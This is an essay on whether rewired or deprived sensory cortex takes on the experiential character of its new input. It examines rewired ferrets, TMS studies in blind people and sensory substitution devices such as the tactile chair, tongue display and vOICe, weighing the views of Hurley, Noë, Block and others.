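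A defender of deference can add that Block's doubt is easiest to imagine in an adult, whose auditory cortex has produced experiences of sound for years and might continue to do so. The ferrets' auditory cortex was rewired before it had received its normal input, so saying that it kept an auditory feeling assumes that it was bound to produce experiences of sound before it had processed any sound. Swindale raised this issue when he asked whether cortical areas have their experiential character innately or acquire it by learning from their inputs.

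The anatomical results weaken the innate view but don't refute it. The kind of map, the cells' preferences and the connections between cells all depend on early activity, and it would be odd if the kind of experience were the only important property that didn't. Someone who shares Block's doubt can fairly reply that these are all matters of function and wiring, which could change without changing the kind of experience.

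It is also unclear what it would mean for the experience to stay auditory. Pitch is central to hearing, but the rewired area has replaced its map of frequency with a map of space. A structuralist would hesitate to call an experience auditory if it had no pitch and instead had shape and position as sights do. But this reply can't refute Block, because it assumes that relations among experiences fix their kind, which is what he doubts.

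The takeover may also be less complete than the phrase "rewired cortex" suggests. According to Georgia State University, Yuting Mao later found in Pallas's laboratory that the auditory function remaining in such cortex was impaired. If some auditory function remains, the same area may contribute both to hearing and to whatever the animal experiences when it responds to light. It would then be too simple to say that the area as a whole defers or dominates.

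### Source and pattern change together

In his 2009 book *Out of Our Heads*, Noë concluded from the ferrets that experience "can vary even though the neural activity underpinning it does not change". This goes further than his earlier paper with Hurley, which allowed that experience may depend wholly on the brain. The Bounds of Cognition's *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) objects that the surgery altered the internal structure of the auditory cortex. The objection is right, and it applies to activity as well as structure. If the ferrets' experience became visual, their neural activity changed too, because the rewired cortex showed sharp responses to the angle of an edge, arranged in pinwheels, which the imaging didn't find in normal auditory cortex.

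Structuralists may find this encouraging. The auditory cortex received patterns of activity from the eyes, became organised rather like visual cortex, and supported appropriate responses to light. If the animals do see, then neither the location of a cortical area nor the fibres reaching it from the thalamus determine the modality, since the rewiring left both unchanged.

The surgery changed the source of the input from the ear to the eye, and its pattern from one typical of sound to one typical of light. It also changed the map in the cortex and the way the input shifts when the animal moves its eyes. Any of these might make the experience visual. The ferret experiments never vary one without the others, so we can't conclude from them that organisation decides whether the experience is visual.

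The ferret experiments do separate the source of the input from its pattern on the narrower question of what shaped the cortex. The eye can influence the auditory cortex only through the activity of the fibres from the thalamus, so whatever reorganised the area must have acted through that activity. It doesn't follow that the pattern also fixes the kind of experience. Someone who thinks that a visual experience must originate in the eye, or must depend on how the animal explores its surroundings, can accept this whole account of how the map forms.

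A map in the cortex also differs from a quality space, because it shows which neurons are next to each other rather than how similar experiences are. Two experiences could be very similar even if the neurons active in each were far apart. We therefore can't tell from the pinwheels how similar the ferrets' experiences are to one another, or whether the lower density of pinwheels in the rewired area affects those experiences. If a ferret does see on both sides, sight is apparently possible despite quite large differences in how the cortex is laid out.

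To separate source from pattern, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed. Sharma and colleagues discuss an experiment in which other researchers partly did this by artificially stimulating the optic nerves of ferrets. The stimulation disturbed the normal pattern of activity, but the activity still travelled along the nerve from the eye. Cells in visual cortex became poorly tuned to the angles of edges, although their map remained normal. Sharma and colleagues caution that the stimulation began late in development and may have been too unspecific to disturb the map. The stimulation also didn't imitate the patterns that an ear produces, so the experiment doesn't show whether an animal whose eyes delivered those patterns would see or hear.

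## What do blind people feel when their visual cortex is stimulated?

Because people can describe their experiences, whereas a ferret can only go to one side or the other, researchers have stimulated the visual cortex of blind people and asked what they felt. Some felt a touch on the tongue or in the fingers, which suggests that activity in the visual cortex can come to produce sensations of touch after the cortex loses its input from the eyes (deference). Others saw flashes of light, which suggests that this activity still produces visual experience (dominance).

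Most of these experiments use transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The experimenter holds a wire coil against the scalp and sends a brief pulse of current through it. The pulse creates a changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces a small electric current in the cortex underneath. The visual areas lie in the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, and a single pulse there can make a sighted person see a phosphene, a spot or flash that isn't caused by light, like the patch you see when you press on a closed eye. A train of pulses, called repetitive TMS, can disrupt an area's function for a while.

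If a train of pulses to a brain area makes someone worse at a task, the area probably contributes to the task, but we don't learn what its activity feels like. A sensation that follows a pulse when nothing has touched the skin or entered the eye is better evidence of what that activity feels like.

### Missing dots and extra dots

In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues applied repetitive TMS to people who had been blind from an early age while they were reading Braille. The readers made twice as many errors when the pulses were delivered over the back of the head as when the coil was discharged in the air. Hurley and Noë recount that the readers also complained of missing dots, extra dots and dots that made no sense. In sighted people, occipital TMS disturbed vision but not touch. From this evidence, Hurley and Noë concluded that activity in the blind readers' visual cortex felt like touch,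 and that Block's doubt about the ferrets did not apply to these readers.

This conclusion is too strong. The readers were touching real dots, so their skin was still sending signals to the somatosensory cortex, which may have supplied all the feeling of touch. The visual cortex may only have helped identify the pattern of dots. If TMS disrupted that step, a reader might well report a missing dot, much as someone misreading a smudged word might report a letter that isn't there. The visual cortex would then affect what the reader feels without its own activity feeling like touch.

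The errors may not have been about touch, since reading also requires language. Amedi, Floel and colleagues (2004), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing*, found that stimulating the rearmost part of the brain interferes with how blind people process words. Kupers, Pappens and colleagues (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, had blind people read the same list of words several times, which normally makes them faster. After repetitive TMS over the middle of the occipital cortex, they made more errors and no longer got faster, but TMS over the primary somatosensory cortex had neither effect. The failure to get faster looks more like a problem with remembering words than with feeling dots.

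Evidence from brain damage is similarly ambiguous. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (2013) describes a blind expert reader who could no longer read Braille at all after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. This is good evidence that she needed the area for reading. But people who lose the ability to read print after a stroke can often still see the letters, so she may still have been able to feel the dots.

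### Touch on the tongue and in the fingers

Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, studied people who had trained on a tongue display, which turns an image into a pattern of electrical stimulation on the tongue. An earlier experiment had shown that this stimulation activated the visual cortex in blind users. When the researchers stimulated the occipital cortex directly, blind people who had become proficient with the display reported feeling touches on the tongue. The sensations were somatotopically organised, meaning that their position on the tongue varied in an orderly way with the position of the stimulation on the cortex. Sighted people who had trained blindfolded and performed just as well reported no such sensations.

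Two years later, members of the same group published a similar experiment, in which they gave single pulses across the whole occipital cortex of Braille readers who had gone blind early in life and of blindfolded sighted people. The sighted people reported only phosphenes. Some of the blind people felt touches in their fingers, and the sites that produced these touches were also laid out in an orderly way across the visual cortex. The number of these sites appeared to be related to how many hours a day the person read Braille, how fast they read and how dexterous they were.

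The participants weren't reading during these pulses, so a disturbance of language can't explain the sensations. This makes the sensations much better evidence for deference than Cohen's phantom dots. But some participants felt no touch in their fingers, so the results don't show that the visual cortex defers in every early-blind person.

Suggestion is a more serious worry, because Amoruso and colleagues easily got people to report sensations in hands they had never had. Hoeft, Wu and colleagues (2008), in *Electronically Switchable Sham Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS) System*, also warn that the coil's clicks and the muscle twitches it causes can lead to bias and placebo effects. Someone who has spent many hours with electrodes on their tongue may half expect to feel something there when a coil clicks behind their head.

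Researchers can check whether suggestion explains these reports. In *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation*, the experimenters sometimes turned the coil on its edge, so that it sounded and felt similar on the scalp but induced little current in the brain. They also mixed in real pulses over places where they expected no phosphene. In the tongue experiment, the trained sighted people were a partial check, since they had practised with the same device and could have formed the same expectation. The orderly arrangement of the sensations would also be difficult to invent. Suggestion may have added a few reports, but it probably didn't create the whole effect.

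### Could the pulse reach the areas for touch?

A pulse over the visual cortex might excite neurons there that in turn excite the somatosensory cortex, which produces an ordinary feeling of touch. In Hurley and Noë's schema, activity in area 2 would set off activity in area 1, which would produce the A-feeling as it always has. Neither area would have changed the feeling that goes with it, so this wouldn't be deference.

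Connections of roughly the right kind seem to exist. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* (Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which Wittenberg and colleagues applied TMS to the somatosensory cortex and measured blood flow in the visual areas. Blood flow rose in early-blind people and, less so, in late-blind people, but not in sighted people. *Increased BOLD Variability in the Parietal Cortex and Enhanced Parieto-Occipital Connectivity* (2012) reports that, during touch, people born blind also have stronger connectivity between the occipital cortex and the parietal cortex, which contains the areas for touch.

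If excitation can also travel the other way, from visual to somatosensory cortex, that would explain the touches on the tongue and why sighted people didn't feel them. The orderly arrangement doesn't rule this out, because connections that kept their order would carry excitation from neighbouring places in the visual cortex to neighbouring places in the map of the body. Current leaking through the tissue from the back of the head is a less likely explanation, because the trained sighted people should then have felt the touches too.

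The reading experiments are some evidence against spread as an explanation of the errors. Stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex directly caused fewer errors than occipital TMS, both in Cohen's experiment and in the one with repeated word lists. If occipital TMS caused errors only by reaching the somatosensory cortex, direct stimulation should have caused at least as many. This doesn't settle where the sensations come from, because a train of pulses that disturbs reading may act quite differently from a single pulse that produces a sensation of touch.

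A direct test would be to suppress the somatosensory cortex for a few minutes and then stimulate the visual cortex. If a blind tongue-display user still felt the touch, the somatosensory cortex could hardly be its source. If the touch disappeared, we would learn less, because the feeling might need both areas.

### Flashes of light in people who can't see

One person who lost all sight late in life through an injury saw phosphenes when they heard sounds. Electrodes on the scalp picked up activity over the visual cortex within 80 milliseconds of a sound. When the sound was meaningful, this early activity differed depending on whether the person saw anything. The phosphenes always appeared straight ahead, even if the sound came from the side or behind. TMS over the visual cortex produced the same kind of phosphenes.

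This case is a better example of dominance than the phantom hand. Input from the ear apparently reaches the visual cortex, and the person sees a flash. The flash's position also seems to depend on the cortex rather than the sound. The dominance is also between senses, so the case provides the example that was missing when synaesthesia was in doubt. But it involves only one person, and scalp recordings can't show what route the signals took.

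In a larger study, *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (2011), 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people spent three months learning to identify geometric figures with a tactile stimulation device. Seven of the blind people said, without prompting, that they saw flashes of light that matched what they felt. Touch activated the occipital cortex in those seven but not in the other eleven, who had identical training. None of the sighted people reported anything visual.

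This looks like the reverse of the tongue experiment. In both, blind people trained with touch, and in some of them the visual cortex came to respond to it. In the tongue experiment a pulse to that cortex felt like touch, while here a touch on the skin came with a flash. People who once saw may find it easier to picture the figures, and picturing them could activate the visual cortex. In that case, the visual experience would have caused the activity. Alternatively, touch may have reached the visual cortex first and produced the flashes there, which would be dominance. The striking match between flashes and activity fits either explanation.

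Designers of visual implants rely on a kind of dominance, in which the visual cortex still produces visual experiences after a person goes blind. Gebrehiwot, Kato and Nakazawa (2021), in *Inducing lateralized phosphenes over the occipital lobe using transcranial magnetic stimulation*, explain that electrical stimulation of the visual areas produces spots of light called phosphenes, which an implant could combine into a crude image. In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported that a woman who had gone blind as an adult saw small points of light when they stimulated her visual cortex with electrodes. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and his colleagues reported that a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years saw phosphenes and recognised some letters when they stimulated her visual cortex through an array of 96 tiny electrodes.

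These women's visual cortex could still produce visual experiences years after it had lost its input from the eyes. But this isn't quite dominance as Hurley and Noë define it, because an electrode isn't a new sense. If the implant gets its signals from a camera, the source is light again, and both dominance and deference predict that the person will see.

The same operation would be more revealing in someone blind from birth whose visual cortex had responded to touch for decades. If the first pulses produced flashes, past visual experience couldn't explain them, and they would strongly support Swindale's view that modality is innate. If the first pulses felt like touches but the person came to see flashes after months of using a camera, the sensations produced by the cortex would have changed to match its input twice, first touch and then light.

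*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* also mentions a blind man who had trouble reading Braille during a period of visual hallucinations and read normally once they had passed. Perhaps his visual cortex helped him read and the hallucinations interfered with this. If so, activity in the same area accompanied visual experiences at one time and helped with a tactile task at another.

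### Strengthened inputs or a new function?

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that blindness strengthens inputs the visual cortex already had, and that the area goes on performing much the same computation as before. They therefore reject the assumption, made in the argument so far, that the visual cortex deals only with vision until blindness brings it something new. They say an area has reorganised only if it receives a new input and performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and if both affect behaviour, and they argue that blindness doesn't cause this.

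Makin and Krakauer concede that the rewired ferrets come close. When researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, a ferret lost most of its ability to detect light on that side. But they point out that detecting a light is a simple task, which auditory cortex might do with the same basic operations it performs on sound. The ferret didn't need the map of edges that had formed there. They also stress that surgeons had to build the new route, so the experiment provides little evidence about what blindness does by itself.

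Some of the best evidence for existing inputs comes from people with normal sight. Merabet and colleagues trained 47 adults intensively in touch for five days, including four to six hours of Braille a day. One group wore blindfolds day and night, and the other wore them only for training and tests. By the fifth day, touch activated the occipital cortex more in the first group than in the second. A day after the blindfolds came off, the difference was gone. New long-range fibres could hardly have grown and disappeared so quickly, so the connections were probably there from the start.

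Fifteen of these people took part in a separate experiment with repetitive TMS over the occipital cortex. The table gives their average error rates, in per cent, in recognising Braille characters.

| Group and day | Before TMS | After sham TMS | After real TMS | Ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded throughout, day 5 | 21.3 | 17.8 | 28.9 | 20.6 |
| Blindfolded only for training and tests, day 5 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 |
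| First group, a day after removal | 22.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Real TMS significantly raised the error rate of the people who had worn blindfolds throughout, but only while they were still deprived of sight. They were beginners recognising single characters, so trouble remembering words is a less likely explanation here than in expert readers. But the groups were small, and TMS only raised the blindfolded group's error rate to about the other group's starting level. Finding a significant change in one group but not the other is also weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between them.

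Most participants who wore blindfolds throughout had vivid visual hallucinations of people and objects, mainly in the first two days, when their visual cortex became more excitable. A few days later, their visual cortex was helping them recognise Braille, but we can't infer from this whether its activity had begun to feel like touch.

The visual cortex contributes to some kinds of touch in sighted people even without a blindfold. In another experiment, TMS over the middle of the occipital cortex made sighted people worse at judging the orientation of ridges under a finger but not at judging their texture. So Hurley and Noë draw too sharp a contrast when they say such stimulation doesn't affect sighted people's touch. Sighted people may picture the ridges, or part of the visual cortex may process orientation whichever sense supplies it.

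Makin and Krakauer favour the second kind of explanation for most of the effects of blindness. They describe a region that sighted people use to recognise bodies by sight, and that in blind people responds to bodies recognised by touch or sound. In a nearby region, the pattern of similarities among responses to different categories of natural objects was much the same in blind people who heard the objects as in sighted people who saw them. The sighted people's visual cortex also contained some of the information about sounds.

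This result matters to a structuralist because the relations among brain responses were similar in the two groups, although one group was hearing and the other seeing. But these were relations among responses to whole categories, not among qualities such as colours and pitches. We may learn similar things about the world from hearing a dog and seeing one without the two experiences feeling similar.

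Work on deaf cats fits the same account. Cooling a small area of auditory cortex left three early-deafened cats almost unable to locate lights on the opposite side. In hearing cats, the same cooling disrupted the ability to locate sounds but not lights. The area seems to have kept its role in locating things but switched from hearing to vision. But cooling a visual area abolished the ability to locate lights in both groups, so the deaf cats' auditory cortex couldn't replace that part of the visual system.

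Makin and Krakauer also cite children as old as 12 who had been born with dense cataracts and gained sight after surgery. The children could see some things right away and were prone to familiar visual illusions. If touch or hearing had completely taken over their visual cortex, it is hard to explain how the cortex could have processed light so soon. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that some light may have passed through the cataracts and kept the visual system working, but they also cite a study of fish in which visual circuits formed without any activity during development.

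Evidence from language is the hardest for their view to accommodate. In *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex*, Seydell-Greenwald, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that the primary visual cortex takes part in processing language in people born blind, although nobody has found major changes in its anatomical connections. Language processing seems very different from analysing edges and shapes, so this looks like a new function. But spoken language also activates the area in sighted people. This supports the claim that the input isn't new, but it also makes the area's original function harder to identify, and so makes it harder to maintain that blindness leaves that function unchanged.

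Makin and Krakauer's account, even if correct, doesn't rule out deference. Deference concerns what an area's activity feels like, which might change without a new input or computation. A pulse over the visual cortex makes sighted people see light but makes some early-blind people feel a touch. If the only relevant difference is that blindness has strengthened the connections with touch, then strengthening existing connections was enough to change the kind of experience. Hurley and Noë's schema would need revising, however, because in it A first reaches area 2 after B has gone. On Makin and Krakauer's account, both reached area 2 all along, and blindness changed their relative strength.

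### What age, practice and connections predict

Three differences between people might decide whether a pulse to a blind person's visual cortex produces a touch or a flash.

| Difference | Prediction | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which blindness began | early blindness leads to touch, late blindness to flashes | touches in the fingers of early-blind readers; flashes in late-blind people | only some of the early-blind readers felt touches |
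| Practice with touch | more practice makes touch more likely | places that yielded touch were related to daily hours of Braille | sighted people with equal skill on the tongue display felt none |
| Connections with the areas for touch | stronger connections make touch more likely | connections appear strongest in early-blind people, weaker in late-blind people and weakest in sighted people | strong input from another sense may also lead to flashes |

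Early blindness and practice probably work together. Early blindness may allow the visual cortex's connections with touch to become strong, and practice may strengthen the ones that serve the tongue or a reading finger. This would explain why sighted people who trained on the tongue display felt nothing on the tongue when their visual cortex was stimulated. Their eyes resumed sending input each time they took off the blindfold, and Merabet and colleagues' results suggest that a day of normal sight can be enough to undo the effects of blindfolding.

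But strong connections explain only how signals from the skin reach the visual cortex, not why its activity should feel like touch. In the person who saw flashes when hearing sounds, signals from the ear apparently reached the visual cortex quickly and reliably enough to produce an experience, yet that experience was visual. If connections were all that mattered, we might have expected it to be auditory.

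Age may explain the difference, as in the timing proposal that Hurley and Noë found shallow. In someone who has seen for decades, a new input might revive the brain activity that accompanied seeing instead of replacing it. The human evidence fits this proposal better than Hurley and Noë could have known in 2003.

To test this, researchers could compare early-blind and late-blind people who have read Braille for equally long and whose visual cortex responds equally strongly to touch. If a pulse still made the early-blind people feel touches and the late-blind people see flashes, the history of the cortex would matter as well as its present connections. If both groups felt touches, the flashes that late-blind people usually report might only mean that most of them haven't practised enough.

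## Do users of sensory substitution devices see?

A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can produce a flash or a feeling of touch that doesn't correspond to anything in the room, but a sensory substitution device lets a blind person find out that there is a cup on the table and which way its handle points. According to Farina's *Neither Touch nor Vision*, Hurley and Noë hold that a trained user's experience changes from touch or hearing to sight, while Block and the philosopher Jesse Prinz hold that it remains touch or hearing, and the debate has reached something like a stalemate.

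One reason for the stalemate is that "see" can mean two things. It can mean perceiving the spatial properties that sight normally reveals, such as the cup's shape and location, or it can mean having experiences that are like seeing. There is good evidence that users do the first, but much less that they do the second.

### How an image becomes touch or sound

In *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), the physiologist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues introduced a tactile-vision substitution system, or TVSS. White, Saunders and colleagues gave a fuller account a year later in *Seeing with the skin*. The user sat in a dental chair whose back held 400 vibrating points in a 20 by 20 square, about 25 centimetres across. The user aimed a television camera by turning two wheels on its tripod. Each point vibrated when its part of the picture was bright, so a white circle on a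 dark background produced a disc of vibration on the user's back.

*Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) describes the tongue display, which has a 12 by 12 grid of electrodes. The tongue is very sensitive and saliva conducts electricity well, so the device needs only about 3 per cent of the voltage it would need on a fingertip. It can also convey shades of grey, whereas the points in the chair were either on or off.

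The vOICe, whose capital letters stand for "Oh, I see", turns images into sound. Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013) explain in *How well do you see what you hear?* that it normally scans the image from left to right once a second, playing higher parts at a higher pitch and brighter parts more loudly. In *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021) used a version in which the pitch runs from 500 to 5,000 hertz and the sound also moves from the left ear to the right.

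In this version, a bright point a fraction w of the way across the image and a fraction h of the way up sounds w seconds into the scan, at a frequency of 500 × 10^h hertz. A horizontal line halfway up becomes a steady tone of about 1,580 hertz that lasts a second. A vertical line in the middle becomes a short burst of all the frequencies at once, half a second into the scan. A line from the bottom left to the top right becomes a tone that glides upwards.

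| In the image | On the back | In the vOICe's sound |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | left and right on the skin | earlier and later, left ear and right ear |
| Above and below | higher and lower on the skin | higher and lower pitch |
| Equal lengths in different directions | equal distances on the skin | a length of time and a difference in pitch |
| Points present together | points that vibrate together | together only if one is above the other |
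| Brightness | on or off | loudness |
| Colour | lost | lost |

The chair preserves relative distances, so a square in the image is a square on the skin, except that the two middle columns of points were at least twice as far apart as the others. White and colleagues' subjects never noticed this. The vOICe preserves order from left to right and from bottom to top, but a listener can't hear how a distance in one direction compares with a distance in the other. It turns half the width of a square image into half a second, and half the height, which is the same distance, into a rise of about one and two-thirds octaves. A horizontal line sounds like a steady tone, but if you turn it upright it becomes a burst, whereas on the back it would still feel like a line. A computer could reconstruct a rough picture from the sound, so most of the information is still there. But the sounds lack a relation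 that a listener would recognise, without having to learn it, as sameness of length or shape.

*Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) calls the vOICe's code largely arbitrary. Haigh and colleagues in effect disagree, because people naturally match high pitch with high position. Both have a point, since this match helps listeners judge height but hardly helps them predict what a triangle will sound like.

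Neither code conveys distance directly, so users have to judge it from size, position and overlap, as people do with a photograph. Most devices also leave out colour. The EyeMusic is an exception. *EyeMusic* presents it as giving blind people both shape and colour through musical notes. It uses a different instrument for each colour it covers. Such a code need not preserve the similarities between colours, because two similar colours could have instruments that sound nothing alike.

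### What users can do after training

White and colleagues tested 25 people who were blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people, though not everyone took every test. Beginners could follow a moving stripe almost at once. When the experimenters let people move the camera and corrected their mistakes, people learned within 54 trials to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart without error, answering in a second or less.

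Six blind users with 15 to 40 hours of practice then judged whether stripes ran vertically or horizontally. They took 1.2 seconds on average, against 1.1 seconds for six sighted people who looked at the same coarse pattern on a screen, and the two groups together made one mistake in 480 trials. Both groups found it harder to tell which edge of a slanted chequerboard was farther away. The blind users were right 83 per cent of the time and took 8.4 seconds, while the sighted people were right 97 per cent of the time and took 2.8 seconds. Much of the delay probably came from having to turn the wheels.

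Seven people who were blind from birth trained for over 40 hours, partly with about 25 objects such as a coffee cup and a telephone. At first they could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by the fifth time they often took less than 10 seconds. They also learned to describe the three-dimensional arrangement of several objects on a table from a flat pattern on the skin, even when one object partly hid another.

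Users can make out very little detail. Someone with 20/200 vision can read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 200. In one experiment that Haigh and colleagues review, novices with a 12 by 12 tongue display reached 20/860, and two of them improved to 20/430 after nine hours. However, Haigh and colleagues calculate that 12 points across that camera's view could support only about 20/2,160, so their true acuity may have been much worse. Nine blind people with 55 to 101 hours of training on the vOICe scored between 20/200 and 20/600, though they only had to get 60 per cent of the answers right, and guessing would give 25 per cent. Even the best of them would count as legally blind in the United States.

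Deroy and Auvray add that nobody has shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. They also doubt that better equipment will remove all the limits, since the skin resolves much less spatial detail than the eye. White and colleagues were more hopeful and blamed the limits on the crude display. The slant test gives this view some support, because sighted people who viewed the coarse pattern also made mistakes, though far fewer than the blind users did.

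### Objects in front of the camera

After practice, many users stop describing vibrations on their back and start describing objects in front of them. Psychologists call this distal attribution, which means perceiving a stimulus on the skin or at the ear as coming from a distant object. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* quotes the 1969 report, according to which the information "seems to come from in front of the camera". White and colleagues found that people reported feelings on their backs while the camera stayed still, but reported objects outside them when they moved it themselves. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, questions whether users need to control the camera for this to happen, and treats distal attribution as the perceptual system's solution to the problem of what is causing the stimulation.

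Philosophers most often cite the account by G. Guarniero, who trained on the chair and published a description of his experience in 1974. He wrote that soon after he learned to scan, the sensations no longer felt as if they were on his back, and he became less and less aware of the pins on his skin. Objects came to have a top and bottom and a right and left side but "no depth". Deroy and Auvray point out that Guarniero, a philosophy student, was hardly a naive subject, and that much argument rests on his few sentences.

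His lack of perceived depth seems at odds with some of White and colleagues' observations. Some of their users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the pattern on their back, as if something were rushing at them. They may have perceived the expansion as approach, but a suddenly larger image also sets off many more vibrators, which might startle anyone. Turning on the same number of points without any expansion would have helped distinguish these explanations.

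Even if we accept all these reports, distal attribution doesn't show that users see. Sounds also seem to come from distant objects, yet we hear them. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compare the device to a long cane, through which a blind walker perceives a kerb without noticing any sensation in the hand. Few people would say that the walker sees the kerb. Losing awareness of the vibrations doesn't show that users see either, because people also stop noticing the feel of their clothes, which doesn't involve vision. Guarniero may have had a touch-like experience of an object several metres away.

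Some users were disappointed by what they perceived. According to Bach-y-Rita and colleagues, experienced blind users could recognise faces and pictures, but they got no emotional message from a *Playboy* centrefold, and they found the face of a wife or girlfriend unpleasant because it conveyed no feeling. Their lack of emotion doesn't show that something essential to seeing was missing. Deroy and Auvray mention that people who gain sight through cataract surgery also feel nothing at first when they look at faces, and those people certainly see. Perhaps feelings about faces take years to develop in any modality.

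### Visual images in people who once saw

The clearest reports of visual-like experience come from people who lost their sight after years of seeing. Ward and the vOICe's inventor, Meijer, interviewed two blind users of the device for *Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device*. Both described detailed visual experiences that had developed within months of intensive use and continued to change over years. After they used the device, other sounds could also evoke visual experiences.

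One user of the vOICe, a woman known as P.F., rejected the suggestion that it gave her only sound. In slides by Meijer (2013), she says it is "definitely like looking at a black and white TV show". Haigh and colleagues recount that she later reported depth, colours, and smooth movement instead of one snapshot a second. She also described perceiving a grey fog through a small slit in her left eye, so her visual system still had some input from light, though this could hardly account for detailed images.

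The vOICe doesn't encode colour, so if P.F. experienced a lawn as green, the green must have come from somewhere else, most likely from what she remembered or knew about lawns. Ward and Meijer accept that their users' experiences probably depend partly on earlier sight. This doesn't make the experiences any less visual, since remembering or imagining a green lawn can be visual too, but it weakens the idea that the device produces them by delivering the right kind of input. The user may instead identify the object from the sound and then picture it.

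*A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* (Maimon, Yizhar and colleagues, 2022) compares a retinal implant with the EyeMusic in one man, GB, who was born with poor sight and was totally blind by 44. The implant stimulated his retina electrically, and he trained on the EyeMusic at home twice a week for about nine months. He located people or objects correctly in 16 of 20 trials with the EyeMusic, 14 of 28 with the implant and 22 of 27 with both together. Guessing would have been right about 30 per cent of the time. The sessions were informal and the mix of tasks varied, so these figures do little more than confirm that he could use both devices.

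GB usually said only that he could "distinguish" things with the implant, not that he saw them. Yet he said that he saw a banana with the EyeMusic, although he took 43 seconds to identify it in one filmed session. If "see" referred to how visual the experience was, we would expect the reverse, because the implant gave him flashes of light and the EyeMusic gave him music. He seems to have used the word for recognising a whole object with its shape and colour. If other users do the same, their use of the word "seeing" is weaker evidence that their experience is visual than it appears to be.

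GB also said that when someone said "yellow", he immediately saw yellow, and that when someone knocked on a door he knew to be brown, he saw it as brown, "kind of", though he described the brown as imagined. The EyeMusic had apparently made his visual imagery quicker and more vivid, especially for the colours it covers. Such imagery could also explain his experience of the banana, although he said he never recognised anything without seeing it "at the very same second". If recognition and image arrive together, he can't tell by introspection whether the image helps him recognise the banana or only results from recognising it.

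The flashes mentioned earlier, which some blind people saw while training with a tactile device, are harder to explain as knowledge of objects. But the flashes did not depict objects, and they too may depend on having once been able to see.

### Do sounds call up lines?

Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues looked for visual processing without relying on people's reports of their experience. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people take longer to say that a word is printed in blue if the word is "red", because they can't help reading it. In the new version, participants heard one of four sounds and pressed the key for that sound. Each sound was the vOICe's translation of a line at a different angle. At the same time, a screen showed a line that participants were supposed to ignore. If training makes people convert the sounds into visual lines, or convert both into some shared format, a line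 whose angle doesn't match the sound should interfere with the task.

Thirty-two sighted people took the test twice, a few days apart, and half of them trained on the vOICe for three hours in between. Before training, this half did equally well whether the line matched the sound (76.3 per cent correct) or not (76.9). Afterwards they scored 92.7 per cent with matching lines, 87.5 with mismatched ones and 92.0 with no line, so mismatched lines lowered their scores but matching lines didn't noticeably raise them. The untrained group also improved, from repeating the task, but the lines made no difference to their scores.

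The design is neat, but the result is less firm than it sounds. The crucial test, whether the effect of the lines changed more in the trained group than in the untrained one, fell short of significance (p = 0.07). A more basic problem is that a third of the training involved matching the vOICe's sounds to pictures on a screen. People who have practised this may well find the wrong picture distracting, even if the sound never makes them imagine a line. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues leave open whether the interference is visual or occurs in a format that several senses share, and whether it is perceptual at all.

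They also asked the trained group to rate from 1 to 5 how much the experience resembled hearing, seeing and using sonar. The average ratings from the second training session show a clear pattern.

| Task | What participants could see | Like hearing | Like seeing | Like sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a sound to a picture | four pictures | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Pointing at a black circle | nothing, blindfolded | 4.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
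| Judging the angle of a line | nothing, blindfolded | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues conclude that recognising objects feels more visual, and locating them more like sonar, at least to people with good hearing. But the only task that participants rated as strongly visual was the one in which they were looking at pictures. When they wore a blindfold and judged the angle of a line, which also involves recognising shape, they rated the task about as low for seeing as pointing. An earlier experiment by Auvray and others, described by Deroy and Auvray, used blindfolded participants throughout and found roughly the opposite, that locating things felt more visual and identifying them more auditory. Ratings for seeing were also fairly high before any training, at 3.4, but participants gave them just after a task in which lines had appeared on the screen. Ratings for hearing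 were near the maximum and hardly varied. None of this suggests that three hours with the vOICe makes hearing visual.

### Sight, touch, a new sense or reading

Bach-y-Rita thought that users see. Maimon and colleagues quote him as saying that he would speak of vision if a person without working eyes could perceive detailed information in space, locate it correctly and respond to it much as a sighted person does. The people who described objects on a table met this standard at least partly. But the standard is about what a person can do, and someone with a good enough sense of touch could meet it too. The evidence for visual-like experience comes mainly from people such as P.F. and GB. They are good witnesses because they remember seeing and can compare the device with it, but those memories may also be why they have the experience.

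People blind from birth have no visual memories that could explain a report of seeing. However, Deroy and Auvray's 2012 review found no documented visual changes among them. Pulses to the visual cortex produced sensations in some trained tongue-display users, but these were of touch on the tongue. The lack of visual reports isn't decisive, because someone who has never seen may not recognise a visual experience. Researchers might learn more from people who are born with cataracts, train on a device and later gain sight through surgery, because they could say whether seeing resembled anything they had experienced before.

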